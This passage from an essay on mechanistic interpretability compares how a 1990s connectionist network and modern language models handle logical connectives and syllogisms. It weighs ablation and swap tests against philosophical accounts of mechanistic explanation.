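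The larger Gemma-2-27B solved problems with both "and" and "or". It had additional heads that attended to these words, and swapping one word for the other had a strong effect through those heads. These heads resemble unit 8, but there is evidence that the model uses them. The researchers studied the 9B model only on "or" problems, where a connective detector would have nothing to distinguish. They also trained small three-layer models that did the task almost perfectly, but with much less separate steps. Berkeley and colleagues' network may be more like these small models, since it too learned only one task.

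Kim and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium completes syllogisms by a mechanism unlike the rules in logic textbooks. Given "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore all A are", the model first tends to repeat the opening premise, which would give the wrong answer, B. One attention head then suppresses B, and others promote the correct answer, C. When the syllogisms used letters, ablating this circuit damaged performance, and keeping only the circuit restored it. The circuit was also necessary for syllogisms in ordinary words, but it was not sufficient when the premises were false, as in "All people are blond".

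One possible reason is that the model was using its knowledge of the words. The subject of the syllogism should not affect whether the model prefers C to B, and when the subject was a letter, changing it made almost no difference on average. When the subject was a real word, changing it reduced the preference by an average of 0.66, though the effect varied widely. An explanation of the letter problems alone would not have included this effect.

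Ablation results also need to be compared with the results of ablating other components. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 logical rules in four models. In Qwen3-14B, ablating 64 heads with identified roles reduced the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.81, while ablating 64 other heads chosen at random increased it by 0.04. In Mistral-7B, however, ablating random heads also did serious damage, so damage alone is weak evidence for the roles assigned to heads in that model.

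Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs of problems that a model had answered correctly in both versions, so their account does not explain the models' mistakes. This left about 75% of the pairs for the Qwen models in one prompt order, but only 35–40% for Llama and Mistral. The models they studied are also not the best reasoners available. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), the top models judged the formal validity of syllogisms correctly 99.6% of the time, while GPT-2 Medium correctly completed only 67% of syllogisms of the basic form.

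### Parts, operations and organisation

Bechtel left the hidden units of the 1991 network unanalysed and later became a leading philosopher of mechanistic explanation. On the account he developed with Robert Richardson and later with Abrahamsen, scientists explain a phenomenon by identifying the parts of the system responsible for it, what those parts do, and how the parts and their operations are organised. In the heart, the chambers and valves are parts, and contracting and closing are operations. Their arrangement and timing explain why blood flows in one direction. A record of when each chamber is full would help scientists find this mechanism but would not explain it.

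Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this account to AI. They argue that researchers should study complex trained networks as biologists study organisms, because methods that explain single decisions do not reveal how the whole system works. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a label saying "phone" on it. A method that highlights influential parts of an image would identify the label but not explain why it had this effect. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that responded to both the image of a thing and its written name, which explained the error and allowed them to predict others.

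Kästner and Crook take three activities from Bechtel and his co-authors. Decomposition divides a task into smaller functions, localisation assigns those functions to parts, and recomposition puts the system back together to see whether the parts account for its behaviour. Berkeley and colleagues did a good deal of decomposition and localisation. Judging an argument requires identifying the connective and comparing letters and signs, and they assigned some of these functions to particular hidden units.

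Their rules partly achieve recomposition, but a stricter version would use the output weights. A researcher could replace each hidden activation with the average for its band and then calculate the network's answers. If all 576 were still correct, the bands would be enough to determine the answers. Any errors would show that differences within the bands also matter. This would test all the bands at once, including those without definite features.

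There may still be several good ways to divide up a network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the search for one true decomposition. Biologists explain cells, organs and whole animals without treating any one level as the only real one, and the best choice depends on what the researcher wants to know. By this standard, a single unit or a combination of bands can be a proper part of an explanation if it helps to predict or control what the network does.

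Williams and colleagues also distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. In unit 8, the activation is the vehicle and the connective is the proposed content. A definite feature describes inputs, so it can suggest a content, but the activation has that content only if the network uses the activation to produce suitable answers. The swap test is therefore relevant to the old dispute over whether bands are symbols. Berkeley had relied on a dot "denoting" a connective, without establishing how the output units use the connective detector.

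### Five principles applied to the logic network

Hu and colleagues draw on the history of neuroscience to set out five principles for inferring mechanisms and a preliminary one about measurement. The table presents each as a question about the 1995 analysis.

| Question | The 1995 analysis |
|---|---|
| How much depends on the measurement? | The researchers chose the bands by eye, and the features depend on which arguments were in the set |
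| Is this the right object to study? | They started with single hidden units, then looked at combinations of bands |
| Does the network use the information? | Not tested |
| What does each component do? | They described the inputs in each band, but did not test one possible role against another |
| How do the components depend on one another? | They found which bands occur together, but not how their effects combine |
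| What stays the same elsewhere? | They analysed one network |

Hu and colleagues do not expect every study to answer all these questions. The 1995 analysis did better on the choice of object than its attention to single units might suggest, because Berkeley and colleagues also looked for combinations and so allowed for the possibility that a rule belonged to the whole hidden layer.

The network in the lesion study had learned the same problems, but Medler and colleagues describe a "not both" detector and a unit tuned to two connectives, rather than a detector for all three like unit 8. Both networks showed some specialisation by connective, but their units divided the work differently. Hu and colleagues expect this pattern to be common, and cite evidence that the algorithm in a language model can stay much the same during training while the components that carry it out change.

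To illustrate dependence between components, they describe an experiment on mice that had to remember which movement to make during a delay. Silencing a planning area on one side of the brain disturbed its activity only briefly. Silencing both sides prevented recovery during the delay, which suggested that each side could restore the other. The equivalent for a network is to remove units together as well as separately. A researcher could remove each of the 1,023 possible combinations of units from a ten-unit hidden layer and test the network on all 576 problems, but nobody could test every combination of attention heads in a large language model.

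### When interventions mislead

Interventions can also mislead. Hu and colleagues report a 2024 finding by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda that when researchers ablate attention heads in a language model, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. A head can therefore be important even if removing it has little effect. Work on zebra finches shows the opposite risk, that a part can seem necessary when it is not. Temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupts a bird's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions that could function without it.

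The logic networks cannot compensate in the same way. The units in their single hidden layer receive signals only from the inputs, so removing one leaves the activations of the others unchanged. When removing H8 caused no errors, then, it was not because other hidden units had changed to make up for the loss. But if two units carry the same information, each would still look dispensable when removed alone.

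A swap that set unit 8 to "not both" while seven other units still indicated "if, then" would give the output units a combination of activations that no training problem produced. The output units have a bell-shaped response, so pushing their net input past μ lowers their activation again, and the network could give almost any answer. A changed answer would therefore show that unit 8 can affect the output, but not necessarily what it contributes to an ordinary problem. The researcher could instead raise unit 8's activation gradually from 0.11 to 0.82 and record all three outputs. A steady move towards the predicted answer would support the label much better than a sudden jump to an unrelated one.
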